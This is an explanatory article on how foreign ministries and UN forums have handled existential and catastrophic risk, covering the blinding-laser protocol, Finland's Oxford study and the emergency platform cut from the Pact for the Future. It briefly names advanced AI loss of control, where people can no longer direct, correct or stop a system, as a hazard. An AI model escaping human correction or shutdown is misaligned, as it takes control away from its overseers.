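# Existential risk in diplomacy: how foreign ministries and arms-control forums have taken up catastrophic risk

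## What existential risk is, and how an issue reaches a diplomatic agenda

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Diplomats have dealt with dangers of roughly that size since January 1946, when the UN General Assembly devoted its first resolution to atomic energy. They have since negotiated over biological weapons, asteroids, the climate and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They have nearly always handled these dangers under separate treaties and in separate cities, and they rarely call any of them an "existential risk".

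The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a study that an Oxford research group wrote with money from Finland's foreign ministry, adapts it for diplomats. Its authors judge the seriousness of any risk by how many people it would affect (scope), how badly (severity) and how likely it is. They sort examples by scope and severity:

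| Scope | Damaging | Catastrophic | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Ozone layer depletion | Global warming of 6°C | An asteroid causes human extinction |
| Local | More regional air pollution | A severe regional epidemic | Genocide of an entire nation |
| Personal | A broken arm | Paralysis after a car crash | Death |

Only the top right-hand cell is existential. It covers extinction and any disaster whose survivors could never rebuild society. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm worldwide, from which humanity might still recover. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The border between the two is hard to draw in practice, because nothing in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of humanity and nobody knows how civilisation would cope. Governments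 also define the terms differently. Congress wrote both into American law in 2022, and in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title "existential risk" means only human extinction. AFpermanent collapse with survivors is therefore a catastrophic risk under American law, though the definition used in Oxford counts it as existential.

The Global Priorities Project lists six main hazards. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could send up enough smoke to block sunlight; in one model, 4,000 detonations cool the planet by about 8°C and nobody can grow food for four or five years. Climate change threatens civilisation as a whole mainly if warming reaches the far end of the range, around 11 or 12°C, when most of the planet would be uninhabitable. An engineered pathogen could be far deadlier than natural diseases, which tend to stop spreading if they kill their hosts too fast. An asteroid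 ten kilometres across could kill everyone, though one that size arrives about once in 100 million years. A super-volcanic eruption could cool the planet for several years, probably without ending the species. Advanced AI could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system more capable than they are. The AI entry is the most dated, because in 2017 machines could still be described as ahead of people only in narrow fields such as chess.

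### Two meanings of "existential threat"

Diplomats use "existential threat" to mean a threat to a state's survival or, more loosely, to its interests. In June 2025 Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, passed on a letter from Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar, who justified Israel's attack on Iran as a response to an "existential and imminent threat", meaning a threat to Israel (Danon 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*). The US government applied the term to interests rather than survival in a letter that the United Nations circulated, which referred to the "existential threat posed to United States interests in the region".

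A month after Sa'ar's letter, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court in The Hague, gave its opinion on states' obligations to one another over climate change. Its president, Yuji Iwasawa, called the matter "an existential problem of planetary proportions", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 23 July 2025* (2025). Here "existential" refers to all of humanity and to other life. The opinion also dealt with the survival of individual states, since rising seas may cover small islands. The judges held that a country that loses its territory does not necessarily cease to be a state.

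A danger to humanity is a reason for rules that bind every state, but a state usually treats a danger to its own survival as a reason for an exception. In its 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice found, by the president's casting vote, that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. It declined to say whether this held when "the very survival of a State would be at stake", which left the law unsettled in that case even though nuclear weapons endanger all states. Because "existential" can refer to either danger, anyone who searches UN documents for the word will count many uses that have nothing to do with existential risk.

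### How a foreign ministry works

Foreign ministries divide their work partly by region and partly by subject. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons usually belong to an arms-control or disarmament department, whose officers know the treaties, draft the country's position and debate it with the defence ministry. In the US State Department, the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security oversees this work. A foreign ministry is responsible for only a small part of global catastrophic risk. In the 2022 law, Congress listed the Under Secretary among the officials to consult on a government-wide assessment of that risk, along with those responsible for health, energy, space, the oceans, the treasury and many other areas.

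Many ministries also have a policy planning staff, a small group close to the minister whose job is to look further ahead. Planners don't manage treaties and rarely lead negotiations. They are freer than the arms-control department to take up an unfamiliar idea, but they have less power to act on it.

Abroad, permanent missions do this work. They are embassies to international organisations instead of countries. The mission in New York covers the General Assembly and the Security Council. Geneva has the Conference on Disarmament and the meetings on biological and conventional weapons, and Vienna has the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's outer space committee. A large country may send a team to each city, while a small one may have a single diplomat for all of disarmament.

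These diplomats usually speak on instructions from the capital. For example, the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 16 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025), from Iran's ambassador, opens with "Upon instructions from my Government". A delegate who hears a good new proposal must report it home before accepting it, and the ministries there confer and send an answer days or months later.

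### The steps to an agenda item: blinding lasers

The Global Priorities Project used the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons to show how long even a modest change takes. The protocol is unrelated to human extinction, but its history is documented from the first speech to entry into force, twelve years after the first proposal in 1986. These dates are correct. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) is the fullest account, written by a lawyer who took part for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the laws of war. It is detailed, but it gives an advocate's view because the ICRC campaigned for the ban.

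An issue first needs a sponsoring state, since even expert private groups cannot introduce a resolution at the General Assembly. For laser weapons, the sponsor was Sweden. In 1986, at the International Conference of the Red Cross, a periodic meeting of governments and Red Cross societies, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a draft that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal. A few governments with an interest in such weapons objected, and most others regarded them as science fiction. The conference only appealed to governments to take care when developing new weapons.

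The sponsor also has to choose a forum. Sweden tried the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, in November 1986 and again in 1987. The First Committee decides by vote, so no single state could have blocked the idea, but hardly anyone was interested. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was a better fit. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on whether battlefield lasers would blind people and how blindness compares with other wounds. Most participants in the last meeting, including officials from 22 countries, favoured specific legal rules and suggested a new protocol to the 1980 convention.

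Lasers still had to be covered by a mandate, the agreed text that defines what a body may discuss, for how long and to what end. The opportunity came in 1993, when public outcry over landmines led France, and then 29 states together, to ask for a conference to review the convention. Sweden pressed until the request included a clause that let the preparatory experts "also consider any other proposal" once they had made significant progress on mines. The clause did not mention lasers, but it allowed the experts to discuss them.

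The next step is a draft text and co-sponsors, the states that put their names to it or, in forums that keep no such list, speak in favour of it. In August 1994 Sweden proposed a ban on using laser beams to damage eyesight, and the ICRC proposed a ban on blinding as a method of warfare. Several governments resisted the ICRC's wording because it went beyond lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

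The conference looked likely to work by consensus, so an objection from any participating state could block a decision. But that spring a Chinese company, Norinco, marketed a portable laser for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre, so governments could no longer call such weapons science fiction. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would support negotiations on a ban.

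The United States changed its mind in exchange for a ban that closely follows the Pentagon's wording, although many delegations had wanted something stricter. The ban covers laser weapons designed to permanently blind the naked eye, but not blinding as a side effect of other lasers, including those that soldiers aim at optical equipment. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four refused, arguing that this would require a way to verify compliance and that there was no time to negotiate one. The conference agreed to ban transfers of the weapons only because doubtful delegations asked their capitals for new instructions and received them by 5 October. It adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

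Follow-up is the last step and the one outsiders watch least. The protocol needed acceptance from 20 states to take effect, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). The Global Priorities Project counted 107 participating states. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) had listed 111 by March 2025 in its *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

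Seven of the twelve years passed before any forum had a mandate that could cover lasers. The talks took less than two years, and collecting acceptances took nearly three. Most of the delay came from persuading governments that the danger was real and waiting for a conference that others wanted for other reasons. In one respect this was also an easy case, because armies give up weapons of limited military utility more readily than ones they rely on, and Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, judged the utility of these weapons to be limited.

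### Forums, and a scale for results

Changing forums gave Sweden the chance of a binding protocol under the 1980 convention, but only if every participating state agreed. The First Committee could have adopted a resolution by majority vote, but it would have had no legal force. Most forums that deal with catastrophic risk involve a similar trade-off between legal force and ease of agreement.

| Forum | Membership | Decision rule | Typical output |
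|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, First Committee (New York) | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Non-binding resolutions, which go on to the full Assembly |
| Security Council (New York) | 15 states, five of them permanent | Nine votes and no veto by a permanent member | Resolutions, some of them binding on all states; statements by its president |
| Conference on Disarmament (Geneva) | 65 states | Consensus | Treaty texts, when members can agree to negotiate |
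| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Geneva) | 128 parties | Consensus | Protocols; reports by expert groups |
| Biological Weapons Convention (Geneva) | Nearly 190 parties | Consensus | Final declarations; working groups |
| Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (Vienna) | Open to UN members; 92 belonged at Rhodes and Kemp's count | Consensus | Recommendations to the General Assembly |
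| UN climate conferences (host city changes) | Nearly 200 parties | Consensus in practice | Treaties; yearly decisions |
| AI summits (host city changes) | Governments that the host invites | Each government decides whether to sign | Declarations |

A rough scale helps compare results across such different forums. A *mention* is words in a speech or text. A *process* is a body, a mandate or a regular meeting. A *commitment* is an obligation that states accept. Sweden's First Committee speech of 1986 was a mention, the experts' mandate of 1993 began a process, and the protocol is a commitment for the states that have joined it.

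Counting how often diplomats mention a hazard gives a fairly good measure of what they talk about, but a poor measure of what they have organised. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN's digital library and found 97 mentions of existential risks. Of these, 67 concerned nuclear war, leaving 30 for all other hazards. Asteroids nonetheless have a working process. Rhodes and Kemp describe how scientists and space agencies track the objects and plan responses, and how the outer space committee carries recommendations to the General Assembly.

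### One hazard at a time, or the whole category

Blinding lasers were a single, definable type of weapon. A state that wants to raise existential risk can bring up either one hazard or the whole category.

There is a decent case for treating existential risks as a single category, because some precautions work against several hazards at once. Nuclear winter, a large asteroid and a super-eruption would all cool the planet and ruin harvests, so a food supply that does not depend on sunlight would help after any of them. Only a general approach could cover a hazard that nobody has yet identified, since it cannot have its own treaty. The Global Priorities Project therefore proposed, among other things, a UN General Assembly resolution that would explicitly name the possibility of human extinction. The project conceded that the direct effect would probably be too small to notice, but hoped that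 negotiating the text would educate the diplomats involved and that later negotiators could cite it.

Existential risk runs into difficulty at the second step, the choice of forum. A biological hazard has a treaty, a meeting in Geneva and an officer in each large ministry who handles it, but existential risk as a category has none of these. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. The General Assembly can discuss almost anything, but the Global Priorities Project thought it debatable whether the Security Council's remit to maintain peace and security covers existential risk as a whole.

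The name may also be a handicap. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. The interviewees disagreed. One thought that talking about global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which sounds more like what officials already do. Another, a former civil servant, hoped that within three to five years someone could tell a four-star general "I work on global catastrophic and existential risk" without being taken for a "doomsday prepper".

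## A foreign ministry sponsors the subject: Finland's project and its successors

Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs treated existential risk as a single category and called it by that name. It paid for the Global Priorities Project's 2017 study and gave the researchers access to Finnish officials. The researchers came from two Oxford organisations: the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. The Future of Humanity Institute described the plan as bringing existential risk "to the international community through diplomatic networks".

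### From an Oxford workshop to a London embassy

On 8 and 9 February 2016, twenty academics and policy-makers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden met in Oxford. The organisers had mostly settled the long-term goals beforehand and wanted concrete objectives achievable within five to ten years. Working in groups, the participants proposed more than 140. The groups' lists overlapped so little that the organisers assumed there were many more ideas to find.

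The participants then rated the objectives, in one session for impact and in another for tractability, meaning how easily someone could achieve them. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, these three came out on top:

- side-events on existential risk at gatherings such as Davos or the Munich Security Conference
- a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies
- international scenario planning for engineered pandemics

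The first two don't require any government to agree to anything. Objectives that would reduce a risk directly, such as persuading a large country to stockpile six months of food and fertiliser, often scored lower than ones that would raise awareness or increase research. The institute admitted that this might reflect the participants' expertise. It probably did to some extent, since researchers know more about research and outreach than about food reserves.

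Later in 2016 the researchers travelled to Helsinki, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. They held a full-day workshop with several government agencies, then had meetings at the Office of the President and with groups in policy planning and arms control.

The authors also collected ideas among themselves and at a joint session with Cambridge researchers in June. Their methods appendix gives a total of 107 proposals, fewer than the workshop alone had produced, and they don't explain the difference. They removed duplicates and anything too vague, too specific to one actor or of little relevance to the international community. Each team member then scored the remaining ideas independently, in random order, for difficulty, value and the resources already going to them. They kept the best 15 and added two more so that no category was empty. After closer study,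 they cut the 17 to six and then to three. Neither the side-events nor the food prize survived as a separate proposal. A proposal for a large increase in research funding was among the last six, but the authors dropped it after feedback from a workshop.

The team presented the study at the Finnish embassy in London in February 2017 (University of Oxford, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*). The lead author, Sebastian Farquhar, told the student newspaper Cherwell that the team intended to keep working with the Finnish government to carry out the recommendations (*World is facing existential risk, says Oxford University report*, 2017).

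### Three recommendations, none about AI

The first recommendation concerned research on solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely with sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere. The Global Priorities Project expected governments to come under pressure to use it as the climate worsened, because no other known method lowers temperatures quickly and cheaply. But it could cause its own catastrophe if the particles were offsetting a lot of warming and a war or pandemic stopped the spraying for more than a few months, because temperatures would then rise rapidly.

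In 2013 geoengineering research received only about $11 million, and no treaty had been designed for it. The report recommended that diplomats learn the subject first and write rules later. Computer modelling would need no legal regime, while outdoor tests that might harm a neighbouring country could need an international one. The report also referred diplomats to a draft code of conduct that included a scheme for compensating people harmed by geoengineering.

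The authors raised most of the reasonable objections to this themselves. Early rules may not fit the technology that eventually emerges. Even talking about geoengineering might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Outdoor research is unlikely to pose an existential risk, so the benefit depends on research rules leading to rules for actual use, a question on which the authors stayed neutral.

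The second recommendation was to plan and rehearse internationally for a severe pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen. The World Health Organization, Interpol and others already ran exercises, but most dealt with natural outbreaks, and those covering deliberate releases tended to use known diseases such as smallpox or plague. An engineered pathogen could appear in several places at once and resist standard countermeasures. Health officials would also have to work with security services to find out whether it came from an attack or a laboratory accident.

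The authors suggested starting with a tabletop exercise, in which the main participants talk through what each would do at every stage. An earlier smallpox exercise had exposed poor preparation in the United States, and partly as a result the government bought enough vaccine for every citizen in 2002. A core group of states could run such exercises without amending a treaty and report back to the formal meetings.

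Planning together, however, may force states to reveal what their biological defences can do. Thorough planning might therefore be possible only among states that trust one another deeply, and the authors named the European Union and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership as the easiest places to start. Planning only within such groups would leave out the rivals most likely to suspect each other of releasing the pathogen.

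The third recommendation, to build international attention to existential risk, was the vaguest. The authors conceded that governments could adopt every measure under it without any tangible result, but still thought it worthwhile, partly because it might persuade one senior person to make the subject their mission.

None of the three concerns AI, although the same study lists AI among the main existential risks. No AI proposal appears among the 17 finalists or in the box of rejected ideas, and the authors don't explain why. The best clue is their rule against ideas that matter mostly to one research community. They dropped compulsory insurance for dangerous virus research partly because they considered it a topic for biologists, and they may have seen AI safety as a topic for computer scientists.

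The institute was also raising AI with governments outside this project. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote the study, gave evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament in April and May 2016, and colleagues answered a White House request for information. So the omission doesn't show that the researchers thought AI unimportant, or that Finland objected to it. Finland later took up the subject in its 2026 call with Norway on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

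### Five ways to build attention

The study offers five options for the third recommendation, and its authors had doubts about all of them.

| Option | The authors' doubts in 2017 | What followed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A UN statement or declaration | States would mostly carry on as before | The 2024 Pact for the Future covers existential and catastrophic risks but has no implementation mechanism of its own |
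| Reports | Too many gather dust | The UN's disaster-risk office and a Canadian government foresight body each published one in 2023 |
| Training courses | Little change in behaviour unless the lessons fit people's daily work | A European network mentored young experts from 2023, though its programme was not a course for serving diplomats |
| Representation of future generations | A weak office is easy to ignore and gives other departments an excuse to stop thinking ahead | The UN adopted a declaration on future generations in 2024 |
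| A UN office of existential risk reduction | The same weakness, plus disputes over money and jurisdiction | No body covered existential threats as a whole in March 2025 |

The clearest result is that the proposed office is still missing. Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues noted this gap in *How to save the world* (2025), as Rhodes and Kemp had a year earlier. The Finnish-funded authors had suggested that a small team could start inside an existing agency, perhaps the UN's disaster-risk office, and become independent later. The UN office did publish *Existential Risk and Rapid Technological Change* in 2023, but that is far less than a permanent team.

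The Finnish project doesn't deserve credit for any of this, since the 2024 UN texts could easily have come about without it. The UN Secretary-General's staff had considered a High Commissioner for Future Generations in 2013, though the idea had stalled by 2017. Wales already had a commissioner for future generations, and Finland had a parliamentary committee for the future. Kinninmont and colleagues cite a count in which 86 of 196 national constitutions give future generations some protection, and some of those clauses, such as Japan's, are decades older than the project.

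*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* also considers a much stronger measure than any of the five, making it a crime against humanity to create a significant risk of extinction through recklessness and negligence, but does not recommend it. The change would require amending the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, which several of the states whose behaviour matters most have never joined.

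### Later efforts aimed at officials

The authors tried the training option themselves by teaching a session at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a school for diplomats, officers and other officials. The session was part of an eight-week course called New Issues in Security. They thought other schools could easily add a day on existential risk, and that the UN's disarmament research institute might teach it too. They advised having participants apply the material to their own jobs. An officer whose job covers biological weapons can use a lecture on engineered pathogens, but it's harder to say what a consular officer should do differently.

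The same Geneva school later helped run the Normandy P5 Initiative on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks. The P5 are the five permanent members of the Security Council. In June and August 2022, a delegation from the school and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, consulted the Geneva-based disarmament ambassadors of China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, and the acting American representative to the Conference on Disarmament. The French region of Normandy and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, supported the effort.

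This was close to track-two dialogue, in which experts and former officials hold unofficial talks to feed ideas to governments, except that these diplomats were still in office. Despite the initiative's broad name, the conversations were mainly about nuclear disarmament and reducing the risk of nuclear war. Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022) describes a breakdown of communication since Russia invaded Ukraine that February. All five diplomats said they wanted the official P5 dialogue to resume when circumstances allowed.

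The organisers hoped that the sixtieth anniversary of the Cuban missile crisis that October, or the G20 summit in November, might provide an opening for dialogue. They thought unofficial talks would be especially useful on emerging technologies, which officials might not discuss until they had dealt with broader nuclear questions. The consultations involved the right people but produced only a shared wish for dialogue and a published summary.

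In 2023 the European Leadership Network, a group of more than 450 past, present and future European leaders, started a project for a younger audience called New European Voices on Existential Risk (NEVER). The MacArthur Foundation, which was winding up its nuclear programme, funded it for two years. The first meeting brought together 53 people from 16 countries. According to the network, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, told them that short-termism was endemic in government and that his own government had been unable to guarantee funding even in three-year cycles.

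NEVER covered nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI. Its members disagreed about AI: one considered fears of a takeover mostly unfounded, while another counted misaligned systems as a significant existential threat. The project held monthly online meetings, paired members with senior mentors, and produced ten commentaries and seven episodes of a podcast called *Ok, Doomer!*. It finished in March 2025 with the handbook by Kinninmont and colleagues. Its most lasting effect may come through its 37 listed members, some of whom could end up in ministries, but it's too early to tell.

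Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, hosted Nathan Sears as a fellow in its Foreign Policy Research and Foresight Division in 2019–2020, according to the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears studied why great powers do or don't cooperate against threats to civilisation. His academic article *Existential security* (2020) proposed a security policy whose purpose is the survival of humankind rather than of any one state.

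The fellowship wasn't designed to make such a change last. It goes to one doctoral student a year, for up to a year (Balsillie School of International Affairs, *BSIA PhD student recognized with prestigious Cadieux-Léger Fellowship*, 2024), and applicants propose their own subjects. The fellow for 2025–26 studies foreign aid (Global Affairs Canada, *The Cadieux-Léger Fellowship*). The ministry gained a specialist on existential risk for a year but didn't create a permanent post.

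Another part of the Canadian government returned to the subject in May 2023, when Policy Horizons Canada, a foresight organisation separate from the foreign ministry, published *Global Existential Risks*. The report predicts that the topic will reach UN agendas, but also notes growing scepticism after controversies around some of the field's leading figures and donors. It ends by asking how governments should divide limited attention and money among threats of different likelihood, some immediate and some very distant, which is a good question but not one that a foreign ministry can give its diplomats in Geneva as an instruction.

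### Why this route tends to end in reports

Finland sponsored a study, whereas Sweden opened its laser campaign with a draft for other governments to adopt. The study addresses its three recommendations to "the international community", and none of them assigns a task to Finland or any other named state. Kinninmont and colleagues criticise this habit. They say that the international community "certainly doesn't cut it anymore" as an audience, and they tell policy researchers to be clear about whom they are writing for.

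The funding is also too short for the work. MacArthur paid for two years and the Canadian fellowship lasts one at most, whereas Sweden needed seven years just to get a mandate that could cover lasers. A project funded so briefly has to produce something before the money runs out, and a report is the one product its staff can finish without anyone else's consent. The Oxford workshop had a similar bias towards work that didn't need outside consent, since two of its three favourite objectives needed only a well-funded private group.

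The ministry staff most open to the subject may have little time for it. Stefanie Babst, a former NATO official interviewed for the NEVER handbook, complained that strategic policy planning often amounts to checking the weekly agenda and organising press conferences. She made an exception for Finland and the Scandinavian countries, so the Finnish case is better explained by the lack of any official responsible for the problem than by poor planning. A proposal that makes sense for the world may fall outside every department's duties.

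The Global Priorities Project would reply that nine years is not long. Experts recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change only in 1988. The project warned that efforts to build attention would appear to stall several times before they worked. That may well be right, but it makes the approach very hard to test, because a slowly succeeding campaign can't be told apart from a failed one for years.

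The best evidence that outsiders can achieve more than a report comes from the narrower subject of nuclear risk. In January 2022 the leaders of the P5 jointly declared that avoiding war between nuclear powers and reducing strategic risks were among their foremost responsibilities. Thomson (2023), a former British ambassador to NATO who then directed the European Leadership Network, said the network had played the leading role among non-governmental groups in securing the declaration. This is the network's own account, and the declaration mentioned these responsibilities without making a commitment.

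Still, the network was asking five governments for one text on a danger they already discussed, which is a much easier request than asking everyone to care about extinction. The episode also shows how much such work depends on relations between the major powers. According to the Strategic Foresight Group, only France, Britain and the United States signed a similar statement seven months later, and they used it to condemn Russia.

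## Agreed United Nations texts on catastrophic risk and future generations

The Global Priorities Project had hoped for a General Assembly resolution that named the possibility of human extinction. Governments came closest in September 2024, when the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a non-binding agreement on reforming international cooperation. In the second paragraph of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), world leaders say they are "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The Pact does not define either kind of risk or use either term in the titles of its 56 actions. An earlier draft included a UN procedure for responding to worldwide disasters, but negotiators removed it in the last four weeks of talks.

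### UN language before 2021

UN texts dealt with the survival of humanity long before they used the word "existential". In November 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations. They warned in the preamble that "the very existence of humankind and its environment are threatened", and in Article 3 they called on people alive today to strive to perpetuate humankind. This language is more direct than anything in the Pact's opening, but the declaration is not binding, and UNESCO's members created no body to check whether governments followed it.

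In March 2015 governments meeting in Sendai, Japan, agreed a fifteen-year framework for reducing disaster risk, which the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) helps them carry out. It covers natural and man-made hazards, including large and infrequent ones, so a global catastrophe arguably falls within its scope. But the text doesn't mention existential risk, and its targets give governments little reason to work on it. One target, for example, is a lower average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. A hazard that has never struck adds nothing to either average, so governments could meet the target without preparing for it.

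Boyd and Wilson's search of UN documents could not pick up work that goes on under other names, such as disease surveillance. Rhodes and Kemp looked directly for such work in a study first prepared in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Stockholm organisation. For each of eight hazards, including "unknown risks", they mapped the treaties, international bodies, expert networks and private efforts that deal with it. They also examined vulnerabilities, the conditions that would make a disaster worse. They meant the maps to be representative rather than complete, and they used expert judgement to assess how well each arrangement works.

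They found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually without clear means of enforcement. Solar geoengineering, catastrophic uses of AI, inequality and some ecological problems, such as nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, had little or no coverage. Resources also differed greatly between related fields. The organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff and €70 million a year, while the ban on biological weapons had a support staff of three.

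Rhodes and Kemp found little preparation for an asteroid impact, even though detection works well. Governments would have to rely on their general disaster arrangements, which they have organised around the Sendai framework. This lack of preparation would also matter after a super-eruption or a nuclear war. Their AI entry is now partly out of date, since governments agreed in 2024 to create a UN scientific panel on AI.

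### Extinction in a Secretary-General's report

In 2020 governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on responding to global challenges. He responded in September 2021 with *Our Common Agenda*, writing that with the nuclear age "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction". In his view, new technologies, climate change and diseases that jump from animals to people had since created several such dangers at once. He called for an effort to define and identify these risks, and proposed a regular UN report on global risks and an emergency platform for responding to worldwide crises. He made these statements and proposals in his own name, and governments had not yet agreed to them.

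UNDRR and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations, took up the call to identify the risks. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) started from 302 hazards that the two bodies had catalogued. They asked disaster experts which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, and used 254 of the responses. They also reviewed the academic literature and held one online consultation before the survey and another after it.

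Ten hazards came out of this:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents (including nuclear winter), radiation, infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes

The paper treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that could create or amplify other hazards. The catalogue appeared to list no AI-related hazards.

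The list deserves some caution because experts could choose only from the catalogue, and people tend to know most about the hazards they work on. The final ten included algal blooms but not asteroid impacts, although the paper uses an asteroid as its example of an event that could cause extinction directly.

Their criticism of institutions is more persuasive, and it fits the Sendai targets well. Governments have built their disaster systems for events of known frequency and manageable severity, and official risk assessments focus on the most likely events. Stauffer and colleagues recommended that governments concentrate on the hazards most likely to escalate, and look for "circuit-breaker" actions that could slow or halt a growing disaster. No government had to approve or respond to the briefing paper, so it counts as another mention on the scale of results, though an unusually detailed one.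 The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss organisation where two of the team worked, paid for the literature review and the survey.

### How the emergency platform disappeared

The emergency platform came nearest of the ideas in *Our Common Agenda* to a working tool for a global catastrophe. Guterres proposed a set of procedures, with no permanent staff or institution, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, international financial institutions, companies and outside experts in a large enough crisis of any kind. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) traces the idea to the financial crash of 2008, COVID-19 and the disruption of food supplies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The UN also had in mind pandemics, biological agents, failures in cyberspace and events without precedent. The platform would only have coordinated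 the response, with no money of its own and no role in prevention.

In March 2023 the UN published a policy brief that described the platform as a "set of protocols". The Secretary-General would decide when to use the platform, after consulting the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, the countries affected and the relevant international bodies. He would weigh how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing arrangements could cope.

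Over the following eighteen months the request shrank with almost every version:

| Version | The request |
|---|---|
| *Our Common Agenda*, September 2021 | A platform that starts automatically in any crisis of sufficient scale |
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Standing authority for the Secretary-General to convene it |
| First draft of the Pact, 26 January 2024 | The Secretary-General should write protocols and convene "an Emergency Platform" when a shock hits several regions |
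| Revision 1, 14 May | He should convene temporary "emergency platforms", one for each shock, and write protocols in consultation with governments |
| Revision 2, 17 July | He should develop protocols in consultation with governments, including criteria for starting and ending a platform |
| Revision 3, 27 August | He should present protocols for governments to consider |
| Revision 4, 13 September | He should "consider approaches" to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities |

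Negotiators protected national control in other ways too. In July they added "national ownership and consent" to the guiding principles. In August they added that an armed conflict does not by itself count as a complex global shock, the UN's term for a crisis that would justify a platform. They also changed the Secretary-General's job from coordinating the multilateral system to promoting its coordination.

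Hoffman, writing when the August draft was the latest, predicted that governments would agree on some type of coordination mechanism, but they dropped it within days. The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024) doesn't contain the words "emergency platform", and the final text has essentially the same request as that revision.

### Who objected

Hoffman found that most governments valued the proposal, and Global Policy UN Watch (2024), a newsletter that followed the talks, reported that the United States welcomed the plan for protocols. Critics wanted different and sometimes incompatible things. Some countries in the Global South insisted that the platform respect sovereignty and stay out of countries' internal affairs. Other critics said that the platform would only add bureaucracy, since the Secretary-General could already convene whomever he liked, and that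 anything beyond convening would require changing the UN Charter.

Opinion was similarly split over the trigger. Some wanted fixed numerical thresholds to keep politics out of the decision, while Guterres thought numbers could be misleading. Hoffman expected China and members of the G77, the main coalition of developing countries, to argue together that a crisis would count as global only once it hurt rich countries. Some G77 members wanted whoever caused a shock to pay for the response, which large carbon emitters would not welcome.

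Before the September 2023 ministerial meeting, the G77 had also warned that nothing in the Secretary-General's policy briefs would enter the Pact automatically. A Russian diplomat told the state news agency TASS that parts of *Our Common Agenda* would create structures that duplicate existing UN bodies.

It's harder to say who removed the platform. Richard Ponzio, in *The UN's New Pact for the Future*, calls the loss of the term a setback but doesn't attribute it to any country. He names Pakistan, Cuba and, at times, Russia as governments that worked to weaken the Pact as a whole. The record is clearer for the language linking climate and peace. Devex's *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future* reports that it was removed after objections from Russia and other large emerging economies.

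The consensus rule helps explain the outcome. Governments had decided in 2022 to agree the Pact in advance by consensus, so a determined minority could negotiate the removal of anything that others weren't prepared to defend. The platform's supporters were also busy with other disputes. Ponzio lists climate, disarmament, financial reform and human rights among the most contentious issues of the final weeks.

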